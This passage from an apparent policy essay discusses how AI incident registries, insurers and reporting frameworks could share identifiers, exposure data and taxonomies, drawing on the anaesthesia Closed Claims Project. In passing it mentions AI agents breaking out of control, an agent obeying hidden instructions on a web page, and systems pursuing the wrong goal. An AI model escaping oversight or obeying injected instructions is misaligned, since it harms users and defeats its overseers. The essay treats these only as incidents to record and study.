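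When somebody reports the first overdose, the registry searches for a matching event, finds none and gives the event a number. Later reporters cite that number and fill in only the fields they are responsible for. If the engineers change their minds about the mechanism, they add a dated entry and leave the old one visible. If a judge later finds that the chatbot did not cause two of the injuries, the legal researcher records the finding, and the database editor decides separately whether to change the count of people affected.

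A researcher can then choose what to count. One incident, three lawsuits and 60 insurance claims would no longer look like 64 events, because they would share an identifying number. The researcher could also use the exposure field to calculate a rate. If each patient had one conversation, at least 60 of the 1,500 conversations were harmful, or at least 4 per cent.

The registry would still need a rule for where an event ends. It could number the faulty update as a parent event and each patient's injury as a child event, so that people could count either faulty updates or injured patients. A lawsuit covering several events could list several numbers. Matching would still go wrong sometimes, as it does in the US crash files.

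### The two published forms

No published form has all of these fields. Seven of the 29 criteria in the OECD's framework are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity of the harm and the type of harm. The optional criteria include the date, the country, the organisations responsible, the system's autonomy and any steps taken afterwards.

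Requiring so few criteria helps people who know little about an incident to report it. But a report could be complete without identifying the AI system or giving a date, which would make duplicates hard to find. The framework is also of little use for finding alignment failures. Reporters can tick a box if the incident is linked to the AI model and explain how in a short answer, but the framework has no separate category for a system that pursued the wrong goal.

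Perset and colleagues intend the framework for governments, national authorities and anyone else who reports incidents, whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory. They encourage authorities to test it and to make more criteria mandatory if needed. The OECD policy directory's entry, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, lists the framework as active and non-binding. The OECD plans to add public submissions to AIM and to test the framework on them.

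The European Commission has written its own templates. Sidhu and colleagues found that these focus on identifying the product, with details such as serial numbers and software versions, while the OECD puts more emphasis on how people were using the system. The Commission also leaves "end date" undefined, so one company might enter the day it fixed the chatbot and another the day the last patient recovered.

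Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that deals with several of these problems. It defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal. People filing reports mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and describe what the system did separately from what they think caused it. The receiving body gives the first report an identifier, which the company quotes in its follow-up and final reports.

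| Field in the sample record | OECD framework | Template by Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | No | Yes, for reports to the same body |
| Model and version | Optional | Mandatory |
| Mechanism | Relation to the AI system mandatory; details optional | Suspected factors mandatory |
| Type of harm | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| People affected | Optional | Optional |
| Exposure | Only the breadth of deployment, optional | No |
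| Reporting duty, causes of action, insurance | No | No |
| Evidence status | Supporting material mandatory | Known, estimated or unknown, for dates and numbers |

Either form would improve incident databases, but neither would connect them to courts or insurers. The missing exposure field is the more serious problem for anyone estimating frequency, though the company could supply the figure later if it kept its logs.

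### What anaesthetists learned from insurance claims

The American Society of Anesthesiologists has shown that claims from many insurers can be pooled. In the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3 per cent of insured physicians in the United States but accounted for 11 per cent of the money paid for patients' injuries, and their premiums were rising sharply. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) describes how the society responded by persuading insurers, from 1984, to open their files on claims that had ended. By 1999 the project had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organisations.

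A typical file held the hospital and anaesthesia records, statements from staff, expert reviews, summaries of testimony and the cost of the settlement or award. Practising anaesthetists volunteered to read the files at the insurers' offices and filled in a standard form with detailed instructions. One of the project's investigators then checked each judgement about the cause of the injury and the quality of care. If that investigator questioned a judgement, a second gave an opinion, and three investigators settled any remaining disagreement.

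The first 900 claims included 14 in which a young, healthy patient's heart suddenly stopped under spinal anaesthesia. Six patients died and eight had permanent brain damage, even though staff had responded appropriately by the standards of the time. No single hospital would have seen enough of these cases to notice a pattern. The researchers suspected that chest compressions alone supplied too little blood to the brain in such patients, and recommended giving adrenaline early.

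The project also found that breathing problems caused a large share of the deaths and brain injuries. The society used this evidence when it wrote standards requiring anaesthetists to monitor blood oxygen and check for exhaled carbon dioxide, which shows whether a breathing tube is in the windpipe. Deaths and brain damage fell from 56 per cent of claims in the 1970s to 31 per cent in the early 1990s.

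That fall does not prove anaesthesia became safer, because the severe share would also have fallen if patients had made more claims for minor injuries. Cheney acknowledges that he cannot rule this out from the claims alone, but he thinks the drop in premiums implies that severe injuries did decline.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports a tenfold fall in deaths under anaesthesia between the 1970s and the 1990s, and says experts widely regard the project and similar efforts by insurers as a major cause. Cheney, more cautiously, notes that the society might have written its monitoring standards without the claims data, and that a study of past claims cannot establish cause and effect. His account is the better guide to pooled AI claims, which could suggest what to fix but could not show, without other evidence, that the fix worked.

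The project could not calculate rates because nobody knew how many anaesthetics the insured doctors had given. The participating companies insured about 14,500 of the country's roughly 23,000 anaesthetists. Their claims also left out some injured patients and included some people with no apparent injury. A separate registry of children's cardiac arrests could calculate a rate because it recruited 63 institutions that could also count their anaesthetics. They reported nearly 300 arrests in more than a million operations, and Cheney gives the rate for 1994 to 1997 as 2.7 per 10,000.

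AI developers could more easily supply the number of uses as a denominator, because their computers log each one. Delay would be a bigger problem for AI, because an anaesthesia claim usually took about five years to close, and a company might replace its model several times before then. Pooled AI claims would therefore be more useful for finding recurring mistakes, such as giving an agent too much access, than faults in any current model.

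### Sharing claims and confidential reports

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers build a shared database from public reports and their own customers' data. It would record the model, the type of harm, the estimated loss, any known root cause and an incident identifier, along with technical evidence such as edited transcripts. Insurers have a precedent in CyberAcuView, which several large companies set up in 2021 to pool data on cyber losses. Some big brokers have begun collecting data on AI incidents, but the industry had no shared resource of this kind for AI when the proposal appeared in July 2026.

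The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, supports an AI incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposes voluntary, confidential reporting of routine incidents and a new law requiring companies to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

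The voluntary track copies a system that NASA has run for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year. NASA removes identifying details, and people who report get some protection from punishment. NIST could start a similar system without a new law, according to CSIS, but only Congress could protect the reports from lawyers' demands for evidence and from freedom of information requests.

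The database was still a proposal in the summer of 2026. An earlier federal plan for a centre to share information about AI threats to critical infrastructure appeared to have stalled. The EU and some US states impose reporting duties, but *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent breakouts by AI agents from independent researchers, companies and government evaluators. GovAI also notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation.

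Confidential reporting conflicts with a shared identifier. The Closed Claims Project removed so much detail that nobody could match an entry to the insurer's file, a lawsuit or a newspaper story. A trusted body could attach the identifier before removing the names, but for a famous case, anyone could look it up in a public database and find the company.

### Why companies and insurers hold back

Lawyers often direct a company's investigation after a serious incident. Legal privilege can protect what the company and its lawyers write to each other, but the company may lose that protection if it shows those documents to an outsider. The company may therefore have good reason to withhold the report that best explains the failure. The anaesthetists avoided much of this problem by waiting until claims had closed.

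A developer that reports a near miss creates evidence that it knew about a danger, which a future victim could use in court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that companies are unlikely to volunteer near misses that could damage their reputations, and cites evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. It concludes that some disclosure will have to be mandatory.

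An insurer with better loss data can set better prices, so it has little reason to share them with competitors. US competition law lets insurers pool claims data, so it is not the main obstacle. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI data go out of date too quickly to give anyone a lasting advantage. Even so, an insurer could withhold its data to keep an advantage for six months.

Both proposals describe AI incidents as less sensitive than cyberattacks, since an attacker learns little from a report that a chatbot invented a medical code. This is reasonable for ordinary errors but less convincing for an agent that obeyed hidden instructions on a web page, because a detailed report could show other attackers how to write them.

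Making the records comparable also requires funding. The anaesthetists' society funded its entire project and relied on volunteers to read the files. Language models could now do much of the sorting, but people would still have to check disputed causes, and a registry would need staff for as long as it was meant to produce comparable data.

Even a well-funded registry will need to revise its categories. Sidhu and colleagues point out that if a registry used a list of AI techniques drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". New categories would fix that, but counts from before and after the change would no longer be comparable. The registry could reduce this problem by labelling one year's incidents under both lists. If 20 of them fell under "unreliable output" on the old list and 30 on the new one, researchers would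 know that a 50 per cent jump at the changeover came from the change of list.

### Whether to keep several taxonomies

Sidhu and colleagues would reconcile definitions but keep several taxonomies. The strongest reason is that mistakes in a taxonomy are easier to repair than mistakes in a definition. Researchers can relabel an incident ten years later if the registry kept the facts, but they may have nothing to label if a narrow definition excluded it. A poor choice of unit is also hard to repair, because researchers cannot later work out how many people were hurt if the registry recorded only "one incident".

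There are also good arguments for using a single taxonomy. Sidhu and colleagues themselves accept that studying patterns across many incidents requires a common one. Insurers need one to pool their losses, and dividing a small group of human coders among several schemes leaves each scheme with little data. Having several taxonomies also makes it easier to pick whichever one supports a conclusion. For example, a company selling deepfake detectors would prefer a chart that ranks incidents by malicious intent.

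Aligning legal definitions has drawbacks too. California's legislators set a high threshold because they were worried about catastrophes, while the EU also wanted reports of fundamental rights breaches. A common definition would force one of them to give up a deliberate choice.

The better compromise is to standardize the facts and units in each record without changing the legal thresholds. Every record would state what happened, which system was involved, how many people were affected and how much they had used the system. Coders would have to choose from a short list of harms and causes. The list would include "suspected misalignment" and "cause unknown", so that coders would not have to attribute every unexplained failure to a lack of ability. CSET, MIT and others could then add their own labels to the same events.
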